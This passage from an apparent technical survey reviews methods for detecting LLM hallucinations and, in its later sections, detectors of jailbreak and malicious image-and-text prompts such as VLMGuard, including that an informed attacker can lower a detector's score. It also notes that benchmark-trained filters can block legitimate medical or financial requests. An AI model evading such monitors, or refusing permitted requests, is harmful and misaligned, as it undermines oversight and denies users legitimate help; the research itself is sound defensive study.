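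Detection also did not improve with larger models, although it had in 2024. HaloScope's AUROC fell from 76.1% with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 to 60.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version on SciQ, and from 70.6% to 67.4% on TruthfulQA. SAPLMA also did badly on the larger model, with 58.4% on SciQ, so the problem may lie in the representations or in the answers. A larger model gets different questions wrong, and its remaining errors may be harder to recognize.

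### Moving the representations apart

Park and colleagues argue that the representations themselves are the weak point. In the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8b, those of true and false answers overlap heavily. HaloScope takes the representations as it finds them. The steering method changes them first, by adding one trained vector v inside the model:

1. Pass a finished question and answer through the model, and at one chosen layer add λv to the representation of every token. The constant λ sets the strength and is 5 in the experiments.
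2. Take the last token's vector at the final layer and scale it to length 1. Call the result r.
3. Compare r with two reference vectors of length 1, μ_T for truthful answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones. The probability that the answer is truthful is exp(κ μ_T·r) / [exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_H·r)], with κ = 10.
4. Adjust v so that a few labeled answers get a high probability for their correct class, and gradually move each reference vector toward the average of its class.
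5. Use the result to label the unlabeled answers, add the 128 most confident ones to the training set, and train again.

For example, if r has a dot product of 0.6 with μ_T and 0.4 with μ_H, the probability of truthfulness is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88. The vector has about 4,000 numbers in LLaMA-3.1-8b, and removing it restores the original model because the model's own weights never change.

The pseudo-labels in the fifth step come from optimal transport. It labels all the unlabeled answers together, assuming that each class has the same share among them as among the labeled examples. If 12 of 32 labeled answers are false, then 37.5% of the total label weight must go to the hallucinated class. The detector is not very sensitive to this assumption. When Park and colleagues reversed the class shares in the labeled set, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell only from 84.2% to 82.1%.

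Training used 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other collections, in addition to the 100 validation examples that HaloScope also uses. With LLaMA-3.1-8b, the steering vector beat HaloScope by 8 to 14 points. It also beat SAPLMA in seven of the eight rows, although SAPLMA had all the labels.

One of their ablations tests how much the unlabeled answers contribute once some labels are available, a question HaloScope left open. With LLaMA-3.1-8b, training on the labeled examples alone gave an AUROC of 80.9% on TruthfulQA. Adding the unlabeled answers raised it to 84.2%, and the gains on the other three datasets were 3 to 5 points. Labeling all of the unlabeled answers would have added another 1 to 3 points. Most of the performance therefore came from 32 or 64 labels and a better way of using them.

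Labels alone were not enough either. When Park and colleagues left out the vector and only computed the two reference vectors from the labeled examples, the AUROC was 52.2%, barely above chance. This test used the final layer, where the classes overlap, so it doesn't measure how well HaloScope's small network would do if trained on a few dozen labeled vectors from a middle layer.

### The rule for a correct answer

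The results so far all depend on BLEURT to determine which answers are true. Many other papers use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. It then combines the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence and the fraction of the reference's words in it into an average called F1. These papers usually count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.3 or 0.5.

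Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Only one of its six words matches, so the F1 is 2/7, or 0.29, and the correct answer fails even the lower threshold. If the reference is instead that full sentence and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five of six words match, so the false answer passes with an F1 of 0.83.

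In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors distort detector evaluations. They had LLaMA-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b answer questions from three collections, then labeled the answers twice, first with ROUGE-L and then by having GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the reference. Three people also judged 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would agree with people more on ordinary answers.

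The choice of labels changed the order of the detectors. On NQ Open with Mistral, a score called effective rank came first with ROUGE labels, at an AUROC of 92.5%, and semantic entropy came fourth, at 83.6%. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, semantic entropy came first, at 72.9%, and effective rank fell to 67.8%. Perplexity changed the most, falling from 85.2% to 58.4%. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

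Perplexity and semantic entropy, however, both scored higher under GPT-4o-mini's labels on TriviaQA with LLaMA. For most detectors, the discrepancy shrank when the prompt included five sample answers, probably because the model then wrote answers in the same short form as the references.

Answer length explains some of the distortion. Mistral answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right, so a detector could score well by flagging long answers. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for LLaMA and 0.89 for Mistral. But false answers did tend to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, using the average length of the sampled answers as a detector gave a mean AUROC of 72% for LLaMA and 71% for Mistral, compared with 75% and 69% for EigenScore.

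Janiak and colleagues tested neither HaloScope nor BLEURT, but Du and colleagues made a similar comparison in an appendix to the HaloScope paper. They relabeled LLaMA-2-7b's TruthfulQA answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC with BLEURT labels | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| CCS, improved | 68.0% | 60.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.2% | 47.0% |
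| Perplexity | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Lexical similarity | 55.7% | 67.8% |
| EigenScore | 51.9% | 67.3% |

HaloScope stays in first place, and Du and colleagues conclude that their result is robust. But HaloScope's lead over the best rival shrinks from 10.7 to 6.4 points, and the order of the rivals almost reverses. Semantic entropy goes from useful to slightly worse than chance on the same questions. With labels this unstable, a difference of a few points between two detectors is weak evidence of which one is better at finding falsehoods.

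HaloScope held up less well when Park and colleagues replaced BLEURT with GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer was consistent with the references.

| Model and questions | HaloScope, BLEURT | HaloScope, GPT-4o | Steering vector, BLEURT | Steering vector, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, TruthfulQA | 70.6% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, SciQ | 76.1% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 81.6% |
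| Qwen-2.5-7b, TruthfulQA | 81.3% | 63.4% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, SciQ | 76.6% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 85.6% |

HaloScope lost 18 points on TruthfulQA with Qwen, the combination on which it had looked best, and SAPLMA lost 14. This may be because both detectors had partly learned to predict BLEURT's judgments, including those that depend on wording, through their labels or validation examples. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but its judgments are probably closer to what a user would mean by a false answer. If so, the figures in the 60s are the better estimate of HaloScope's performance on TruthfulQA with these two models.

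*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a later and larger comparison, evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six collections of text. A baseline that only measures text similarity, with no access to the model, could score almost perfectly by exploiting clues left by how common benchmarks were built. Under controlled conditions, most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the paper's own method, DRIFT, which uses changes in representations between layers. Both learn from labeled answers. This agrees with the results on LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, where hidden representations carried a signal but labels were often needed to make full use of it.

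HaloScope's published tests don't include a detector based on answer length. Adding one would take almost no work and would show whether the directions HaloScope finds reflect more than length.

### Transfer to other questions

A detector will often be used on kinds of questions it was not trained on. Du and colleagues report that HaloScope transfers well, with an AUROC of 76.3% on TruthfulQA using a subspace from TriviaQA, compared with 78.6% using one from TruthfulQA itself. However, they transferred only the subspace, using it to score unlabeled TruthfulQA answers and then training a new classifier on those answers. The experiment shows that the directions in the two collections are similar enough to produce usable pseudo-labels, but not that a trained detector would work on new kinds of questions. Du and colleagues list a drastic shift between the unlabeled and test data as a limitation.

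In a more demanding test, Park and colleagues trained their steering vector on TruthfulQA and applied it to TriviaQA without retraining. The AUROC was 79.8%, compared with 84.0% for a vector trained on TriviaQA. That loss of about 4 points is small given that the transfer requires no new labels, and it suggests that some of what the vector learns is common to both datasets. Both consist of short factual questions in English, however, so a deployed system would face a larger change.

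### Long answers

Nearly all of these experiments use answers of a sentence or less. In a longer answer, the date of an event can be right while the people involved are made up, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which part is wrong. HaloScope can score each sentence separately. In a test on 1,908 sentences from generated biographical articles, it reached 79.4% with LLaMA-2-7b, compared with 76.8% for the improved CCS.

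In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations in individual names, dates and citations. They prompted models for long, detailed answers on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail may be mislabeled.

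Their detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier. For each token it computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the token's hidden representation at a layer near the top, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training starts by fitting every token's label and gradually shifts to fitting only the highest score in each entity, so that the probe can focus on the tokens that indicate an error.

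With Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 87% on long answers. A version that also made small trained adjustments to the model reached 90%, while semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 71%. The linear probe adds almost no computation and can flag an entity as soon as the model has written it, whereas semantic entropy requires several more samples.

Claude's labels need the same scrutiny as BLEURT's. A person checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If Claude made errors at random at these last two rates, then by the previous section's formula for AUROC on noisy labels, even a perfect detector would score at most about 82%, whatever the share of hallucinated entities.

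The probes scored 87% and 90%, so the labeling errors can't be both that common and random. Claude may label real answers more accurately than it labels the altered Wikipedia passages. Or the probes, which were trained on labels from the same procedure, may have learned to predict some of its mistakes. A larger test set labeled by people would show which explanation is right.

Labels are expensive to collect, but people may not have to collect them again for every model. Obeso and colleagues found that annotated answers from one model could be used to train effective probes on others. This weakens one of the main arguments for using unlabeled data, that people would otherwise have to label new answers each time a model changes.

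Probes trained on long text also did well on short questions, but those trained on short questions did not detect hallucinations well in long text. HaloScope's unlabeled answers came mostly from short question-answering, so an engineer who wants to monitor long reports should collect long reports for the unlabeled mixture.

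## Hallucination scores computed token by token

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty at each token with two scores, NCI and fDBD, which Litian Liu and Yao Qin first developed for image classifiers. Both scores need only a single answer and the model's own output layer, whereas HaloScope, the steering vector and the linear probes must be trained on collected answers.

### Closeness to one token and distance from the others

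At each step, the model computes a last-layer vector z for the text so far. The output layer stores a weight vector w_v and a bias b_v for every token v, and the token's logit is w_v·z + b_v. Let c be the token with the highest logit, and let μ be the average of z over the training data. The first score is

NCI = w_c·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

This equals the length of w_c times the cosine of the angle between w_c and z − μ, so it is high when the two vectors point the same way. The idea comes from neural collapse, a pattern in well-trained image classifiers where the features for each class cluster together and align with that class's weight vector. The features of an image from an unknown class should align less well.

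The second score, fDBD, uses the boundaries between tokens. For any other token r, the distance from z to the boundary at which r draws level with c is

D_r = [(w_c·z + b_c) − (w_r·z + b_r)] / ‖w_c − w_r‖

The numerator of D_r is c's lead over r in logits, and the denominator converts that lead to a distance. A third token may have a higher logit than both c and r where they tie, so D_r can underestimate how far z must move before r has the highest logit. Liu and colleagues prove that D_r is exact for the nearest boundary. The fDBD score is the average of D_r / ‖z − μ‖ over all tokens other than c.

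High values of both scores indicate certainty. The detector averages the score over all tokens in the answer and flags the answer if the average falls below a threshold.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only Canberra, Sydney and Perth, with weight vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), no biases, and μ at the origin. For z = (0.8, 0.6), the logits are 3.2, 1.8 and −1.8, so Canberra is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.80. The length of z is 1, so NCI is 3.2. Canberra's weight vector is at distance 5 from each of the others, so z is 1.4/5 = 0.28 from the boundary with Sydney and 5/5 = 1 from the boundary with Perth. fDBD is the average of these two distances, 0.64.

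| z | Top token | Probability | NCI | fDBD, nearest token only | fDBD, both other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Canberra | 0.96 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Canberra | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| (1.6, 1.2) | Canberra | 0.94 | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1) | Sydney | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Doubling z from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2) raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.94 but leaves both scores unchanged. With no biases and μ at the origin, the scores depend only on the direction of z. This is the main way they differ from perplexity, though the difference may be smaller in practice because Llama models already rescale z before the output layer.

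The last row shows two weaknesses. The vector (0, 1) points along Sydney's weight vector, but its NCI is lower than that of the uncertain Canberra prediction at (0.8, 0.6), because NCI cannot exceed the length of the top token's weight vector. If the question is about Australia's capital, the confident wrong answer, Sydney, also has the same fDBD over both other tokens (0.80) as the confident right answer, Canberra.

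Suppose the three tokens of the answer "It is Canberra" have fDBD scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.64. The answer's score is their average, 0.81. If the token scoring 0.64 appeared in a 50-token answer and the other 49 tokens scored 0.9, the average would be 0.895, so a single low score, which indicates uncertainty, hardly affects the score of a long answer. Averaging works better when many tokens in a wrong answer have low scores.

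### Adapting the scores to language models

Since the training average μ is usually unavailable for a language model, Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. They argue that the average feature of a well-trained classifier should lie near this point of greatest uncertainty. Minimizing the variance of the logits gives

z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺WᵀPb

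where W holds the weight vectors as rows, b holds the biases, P subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalized matrix inverse. If Canberra had a bias of 1 in the example, all three logits would be equal at (−0.25, 0). Llama-3.2-3B has no biases in its output layer, so z* is simply the origin.

On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, NCI had an AUROC of 66.1% with the origin and 62.8% with an average computed from CSQA's training questions, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. The origin is usable as a stand-in for the true training average, but these results don't show that the two are close. The origin may work because measuring angles from it is useful in itself.

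The second change is to fDBD, which would otherwise average over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Most of them are irrelevant at any given step, so Liu and colleagues use only the k tokens with the highest logits after the top one, which also reduces computation. The AUROC on CSQA was 68.6% with k = 1, peaked at 69.2% with k = 1,000 and was 68.2% with the whole vocabulary. These differences are small for a test with 1,221 questions. Choosing k also requires questions with known answers, so only the version that uses every token needs no labels.

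A language model may draw its next token at random. At (0.8, 0.6) in the example, it would write "Sydney" about one time in five, but both scores would still measure how strongly it favored Canberra. Liu and colleagues expect such mismatches to be brief, because the model's predictions tend to be uncertain after an unlikely token. Whether or not this explanation is right, the mismatch did little harm in their tests. They varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, with higher temperatures making unlikely tokens more common. On CSQA, fDBD stayed between 68% and 69%, NCI between 66% and 68%, and perplexity between 62% and 63%. A version of NCI that used the token actually drawn did about equally well.

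### Results on reasoning questions

The main experiments used CSQA and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final letter or number, which counted as correct if it matched the answer key. This grading avoids the unreliable text-similarity labels of the earlier hallucination experiments, but it also counts a lucky guess after bad reasoning as correct.

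| Model and questions | Perplexity | Best other method | NCI | fDBD, all tokens | fDBD, chosen k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 63.23% | 66.01% (top probability) | 66.07% | 68.15% | 69.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 69.63% | 74.29% (SelfCheckGPT) | 76.32% | 75.59% | 76.36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 72.85% | 71.48% (lexical similarity) | 74.41% | 75.80% | 76.20% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 61.94% | 68.01% (self-evaluation) | 71.60% | 71.50% | 72.47% |
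| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.54% | 76.22% (SelfCheckGPT) | 75.83% | 77.19% | 77.19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 71.66% | 74.17% (average token probability) | 78.19% | 77.08% | 78.22% |

fDBD with a chosen k came first in every row, but some of the margins are very small. On CSQA with Llama, NCI beat the top softmax probability by only 0.06 points. On GSM8K with Qwen, it lost to SelfCheckGPT. The AQuA set has only 254 questions, so chance alone typically moves an AUROC there by about 3 points. Differences between detectors vary somewhat less, since all of them score the same answers.

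fDBD's advantage over perplexity is more convincing because it recurs. Even without a chosen k, fDBD beat perplexity in all six rows, and it also did so on all three datasets with the larger Qwen-3-32B. The nine leads range from 3 to 11 points. NCI was less reliable with the larger model and fell behind perplexity on GSM8K, at 75.8% against 76.9%.

The sampling methods drew only three answers per question, which may have lowered their scores, though SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose only from 66.0% to 66.5% when Liu and colleagues gave it ten samples on AQuA with Llama. Correct solutions can use different steps, so disagreement between samples is a weaker sign of error here than in short factual answers.

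On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, NCI reached 68.2%, fDBD 67.8% and perplexity 63.8%, with another language model judging the answers, so the scores are still somewhat useful on questions that invite popular misconceptions. NCI and fDBD increased the time to generate a token by about 2%, from 31.94 milliseconds without a detector to 32.54 with NCI and 32.71 with fDBD.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores' advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long and there are few steps to average over. An engineer therefore has less reason to choose these scores for checking one-line factual answers than for checking worked solutions.

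### Energy and the tokens that carry the answer

Researchers have also adapted the energy score. The simplest version computes the energy of the logits at each step and averages it over the answer. *D²HScore* (2025) and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) both use this version as a baseline. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead combines energy with several sampled answers grouped by meaning. This can help when all the samples agree, because their logits can still differ.

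*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) defines spilled energy as the difference between the logit of the token chosen at one step and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits at the next step. For example, if the model chooses "Canberra" with a logit of 3.2 and the next step's logits are 4, 0 and 0, the second quantity is log(e⁴ + 2) ≈ 4.04, and the spilled energy is 4.04 − 3.2 = 0.84.

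The model's probabilities don't require the two quantities to be equal. Adding 10 to every logit at the next step would increase the spill by 10 without changing any probability. Minut and colleagues argue that the quantities should be equal because both represent the probability of the same text, and that a gap therefore suggests an error, but support for this score has to come from experiments. Their definition also equates the difference with its own negative, so an implementation would need to be tested on known errors to see whether higher or lower values indicate a mistake.

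With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 73.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for the chosen token's logit. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the others averaged 64.2%. Results varied widely by task. Spilled energy reached 93.0% on a version of the question set HotpotQA but only 47.7% on classifying movie reviews, where a probe trained on the same task reached 96%. A score that needs no training therefore seems the best choice when nobody can predict what users will ask.

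These results also depend on finding the right tokens. Minut and colleagues prompt the model for a brief answer to locate the exact answer, such as "Rome", within the text, and score only those tokens. This raised the average AUROC of spilled energy by about 24%, compared with 9% for the logit. Without this step, spilled energy gave false alarms on punctuation and on words that open a sentence, where many continuations are equally good.

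NCI and fDBD should face the same problem, because uncertainty between two synonyms looks like uncertainty between two facts. Both average over every token, yet they still work on reasoning questions, possibly because a mistake in a calculation affects many later steps, while a wrong capital city may affect only one token. Scoring only the answer tokens might improve both scores on short factual questions.

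### Distance from typical answers

The Mahalanobis distance needs a sample of normal vectors, which raises the problem of missing training data again. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) solves it by collecting the model's own answers, keeping those that pass a correctness test, and fitting a distribution to their token vectors. The score of a new answer is its tokens' average distance from that distribution. The method requires known correct answers, so it is closer to a trained detector than to fDBD.

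More conventional out-of-distribution scores, which use the representation of a whole input or response, have done badly at finding hallucinations. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12. They suggest that false answers come from the same model as true ones, so their representations need not look unusual. This objection doesn't apply to *AP-OOD* (2026), which uses token vectors for the older task of recognizing unfamiliar texts in summarization and translation.

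Density among sampled answers has a related weakness. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), true answers lay in denser regions than false ones when fewer than half of the samples were false. The pattern reversed when more than three quarters were false, because false answers were then typical.

Agnimo and colleagues also found that the scores' ranking on one dataset hardly predicted their ranking on another. With the model fixed, the rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. If NCI and fDBD behave similarly, their success on reasoning questions is weak evidence of how they would rank on other tasks. Response length can also help predict hallucinations. When Llama-2-13B answered from supplied documents, the token count of its response gave an AUROC of 75%, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues did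 not include length in their comparison, even though harder problems may well produce longer solutions.

### Errors made with confidence

Uncertainty scores miss confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found such errors even on questions that the model could answer. They kept TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the wording around the question. Depending on the model and prompt, 3% to 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

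Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the difference between that probability and the second most probable token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated equal numbers of correct and false answers. Between 9% and 43% of the false answers were still classified as certain.

This is the miss rate of a detector at its best cutoff, which every imperfect detector has. The recurrence of these errors is better evidence that they are a distinct problem. On Natural Questions with the probability measure, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already reported that such errors recur across settings.

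The top token's lead over the second is closely related to fDBD with k = 1, which rescales the same lead measured in logits. With the base version of Mistral-7B, this measure classified 18% of the errors on TriviaQA and 42% of those on Natural Questions as certain. Simhi and colleagues did not test fDBD, but it would probably miss many of the same errors.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the problem of confident false answers worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's false answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned model, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The effect on geometric scores is less clear, because fDBD scored 68.2% on CSQA with the tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B and 62.7% with the base version.

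Hidden representations from earlier in the model may help with confident errors. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 15 to decide when the model should withhold its answer. The probe's success rate was only slightly lower on confident errors than on errors in general, whereas certainty-based methods did much worse on confident errors. Raising the share of confident errors in the training data to 65% improved the probe further. But training the probe requires answers labeled as true or false, which NCI and fDBD were designed not to need.

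## How well malicious image-and-text prompts are detected

VLMGuard applies the same two stages to prompts that HaloScope applies to answers. Fang and colleagues tested it on the open models LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using three mixtures of prompts from published collections.

The JailBreakV mixture combines 28,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with 20,000 harmless prompts from an image-captioning dataset. The other two mixtures take their harmless prompts and some of their malicious ones from VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models. One adds malicious prompts from MLLMGuard, a broad safety benchmark, and the other adds prompts from MSSBench, where the danger of a request depends on the situation.

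Malicious prompts made up 0.5% of each training mixture but 45% to 59% of each test set. The results therefore measure how well a detector ranks prompts, not what share of the prompts it flags would be malicious in ordinary use.

### VLMGuard against other detectors

| Detector | JailBreakV mixture | MLLMGuard mixture | MSSBench mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard, Qwen | 98.06% | 94.37% | 91.95% | 94.79% |
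| VLMGuard, LLaVA | 96.58% | 91.94% | 90.47% | 93.00% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 94.18% | 86.41% | 87.62% | 89.40% |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA | 90.27% | 88.87% | 86.46% | 88.53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | 91.76% | 81.27% | 82.95% | 85.33% |
| ASTRA, LLaVA | 90.13% | 82.11% | 79.34% | 83.86% |
| ASTRA, Qwen | 94.03% | 80.52% | 73.54% | 82.70% |
| Gradient Cuff, Qwen | 94.56% | 73.57% | 73.55% | 80.56% |
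| HiddenDetect, Qwen | 83.32% | 70.34% | 76.04% | 76.57% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 85.39% | 61.41% | 61.90% | 69.57% |

Fang and colleagues used models as judges by showing them each prompt and asking for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the request would lead to a harmful answer. The best judge was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. VLMGuard's average was higher than GPT-5.4's by 5.4 points with Qwen and 3.6 points with LLaVA.

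The comparison somewhat favors VLMGuard, which was trained on prompts from the same benchmarks and had its settings chosen using 100 labeled prompts. GPT-5.4 was given no examples and had to infer each benchmark's definition of harmful. Adding a few labeled examples to its instructions might have narrowed the gap.

HiddenDetect and ASTRA are more similar to VLMGuard because they also use a model's internal activations. HiddenDetect compares these activations with a reference for how the model refuses requests, built from hand-written refusal prompts. ASTRA needs attack examples generated for each model. Neither method learns from ordinary user prompts.

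HiddenDetect beat ASTRA with LLaVA but lost to it with Qwen, where HiddenDetect's average was 12 points lower than with LLaVA. VLMGuard's average differed by less than 2 points between the two models. But on the MLLMGuard mixture with LLaVA, VLMGuard led HiddenDetect by only 3 points, about the same as the spread between VLMGuard's own runs, so that comparison is nearly a tie.

Comparing VLMGuard with Guardrank, a detector trained on fully labeled data, gives some idea of how much the missing labels matter. With LLaVA, Guardrank reached 98.03% on the JailBreakV mixture, 92.17% on MLLMGuard and 88.14% on MSSBench. VLMGuard was 1.5 points behind on JailBreakV, level on MLLMGuard and 2.3 points ahead on MSSBench. The JailBreakV result is impressive because VLMGuard's training set contained only 80 malicious prompts, while the full training set contains 22,377. But Guardrank is a different detector,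 so its lower score on MSSBench doesn't show that labels do harm. Training VLMGuard's own classifier on the true labels would measure their value more directly.

VLMGuard's AUROC rose with a larger model, reaching 99.05% on the JailBreakV mixture with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. With the same model, it reached 97.48% on the MSSBench mixture, where HiddenDetect and ASTRA both reached 83.55%. HaloScope, by contrast, did worse on the largest LLaMA-3.1 model than on the smallest.

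The table also includes the 72B model as a judge, with an AUROC of 82.95% on the MSSBench mixture. A detector using the same model's hidden representations scored 14.5 points higher than the model did when asked directly. Either or both of two explanations could account for the gap. The representations may hold information about malice that the model's answer leaves out, and the detector may have learned how this benchmark separates malicious prompts from benign ones, through its 100 labeled prompts and its training on the benchmark's own data. Testing a judge with access to the same 100 labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

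### What the picture contributes

Fang and colleagues tested whether the images matter by replacing the vision-language model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepts only text, and running VLMGuard on its representations. On the MSSBench mixture, the AUROC fell from 91.95% to 79.65%.

The text alone is therefore enough to distinguish many malicious prompts from benign ones. This makes sense for VLGuard, which includes some requests to describe a picture and others for risky advice about the same picture. But text can't be enough when the danger depends on what the picture shows.

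The picture may not account for the whole 12-point difference, because the text-only model and the vision-language model had different training as well as different inputs. The vision-language model's representations may suit the detector better. Running Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same prompts without their pictures would isolate the effect of the image.

As a rough check, the models were also used as judges and asked directly whether prompts were malicious. On this mixture, the text-only model had an AUROC of 62.84% and the 7B vision-language model had 66.33%. Changing the model and input therefore improved the judge by less than 4 points, compared with 12 points for VLMGuard. The picture, or the training that comes with it, seems to affect the model's representations much more than its direct answers.

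### Recognizing malice or recognizing a dataset

When benign and malicious prompts come from different collections, a detector can get a high AUROC by identifying which collection each prompt came from. A request for a caption may differ from a jailbreak in length, format and vocabulary, but none of these differences makes a prompt malicious.

Fang and colleagues tested whether differences between collections explained these results by taking both malicious and benign prompts from VLGuard. With Qwen, VLMGuard reached 91.06%, compared with 84.05% for ASTRA and 68.76% for HiddenDetect. VLMGuard scored only about 1 point higher on the MSSBench mixture and 3 points higher on the MLLMGuard mixture, so differences between collections can't explain most of its success on those two. ASTRA did better on VLGuard alone than on either mixture, the opposite of what we would expect if mixing sources had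 made the task easy.

The control is limited because people who write harmful and harmless requests for the same dataset may still phrase them differently or choose different kinds of pictures. It also doesn't cover the JailBreakV mixture, where the two classes share no source and VLMGuard's AUROC is highest. It would have been useful to pair the same jailbreaks with several benign collections.

It is unclear where some of the benign prompts in the MSSBench mixture came from. Fang and colleagues write that the benign prompts come from VLGuard, but the mixture's training and test sets contain 1,911 of them and VLGuard has only 1,581, so at least 330 must have come from somewhere else. MSSBench has 376 benign prompts of its own. If the extra prompts came from there, each collection supplied both benign and malicious prompts, and a detector would gain less from recognizing a prompt's source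 than the description suggests.

Transfer to new datasets is a better test, because a detector that has only learned the peculiarities of its training datasets should fail on others. Fang and colleagues trained VLMGuard on the MLLMGuard mixture and applied it without retraining to the JailBreakV mixture, whose benign and malicious prompts both came from unfamiliar sources. The AUROC was 94.83%, only 3 points below that of a detector trained on the JailBreakV mixture.

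This is good evidence that VLMGuard learns more than how to tell its training datasets apart. But the JailBreakV mixture is also the easiest of the three for nearly every method. Gradient Cuff, which measures how small changes in the prompt affect a model's tendency to refuse, reached 94.56% there, and GPT-5.4 reached 94.18%. Neither had trained on any of the mixtures. Even perplexity did far better there than on the other two. The transfer result therefore doesn't show how well VLMGuard would do on unfamiliar prompts that are hard to classify.

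These benchmarks were also not designed with VLMGuard in mind. An attacker who knows how the detector works can lower its AUROC on the MSSBench mixture from 91.95% to 82.36%.

### Requests that only a benchmark would call malicious

VLMGuard's formal definition of a malicious prompt depends on intent, but Fang and colleagues use each benchmark's own labels, some of which have little to do with intent. In their examples from VLGuard, a request for medical treatment advice gets a much higher maliciousness score than a request to describe the same picture, as does a request for financial advice based on an advertisement.

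Most people who ask such questions mean no harm, but a company may still want its assistant to decline them, so the labels are reasonable as a policy. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that "malicious" covers situationally unsafe requests and requests for restricted advice as well as jailbreaks. They kept the original labels so that their results could be compared with those of other detectors. A high AUROC therefore means that a detector agrees with a benchmark's policy. A hospital that wants its assistant to answer medical questions would need different labels, and a detector trained on VLGuard could block many of the hospital's legitimate users.

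They also checked that the malicious prompts work as attacks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the prompts, and the 72B version judged whether each answer was unsafe and followed the request. Depending on the mixture, 94% to 98% of the answers were judged to meet both criteria. This shows that the smaller model rarely refuses, but it is weaker evidence that the prompts are dangerous, because an overly strict judge could label an ordinary answer to a medical question unsafe. Applying the same judge to answers to benign prompts would have shown how strict it is.

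### When classifiers learn phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that classifiers of this general kind learn surface patterns. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on text-only models' representations of the last token, with every prompt labeled. Accuracy was almost always above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

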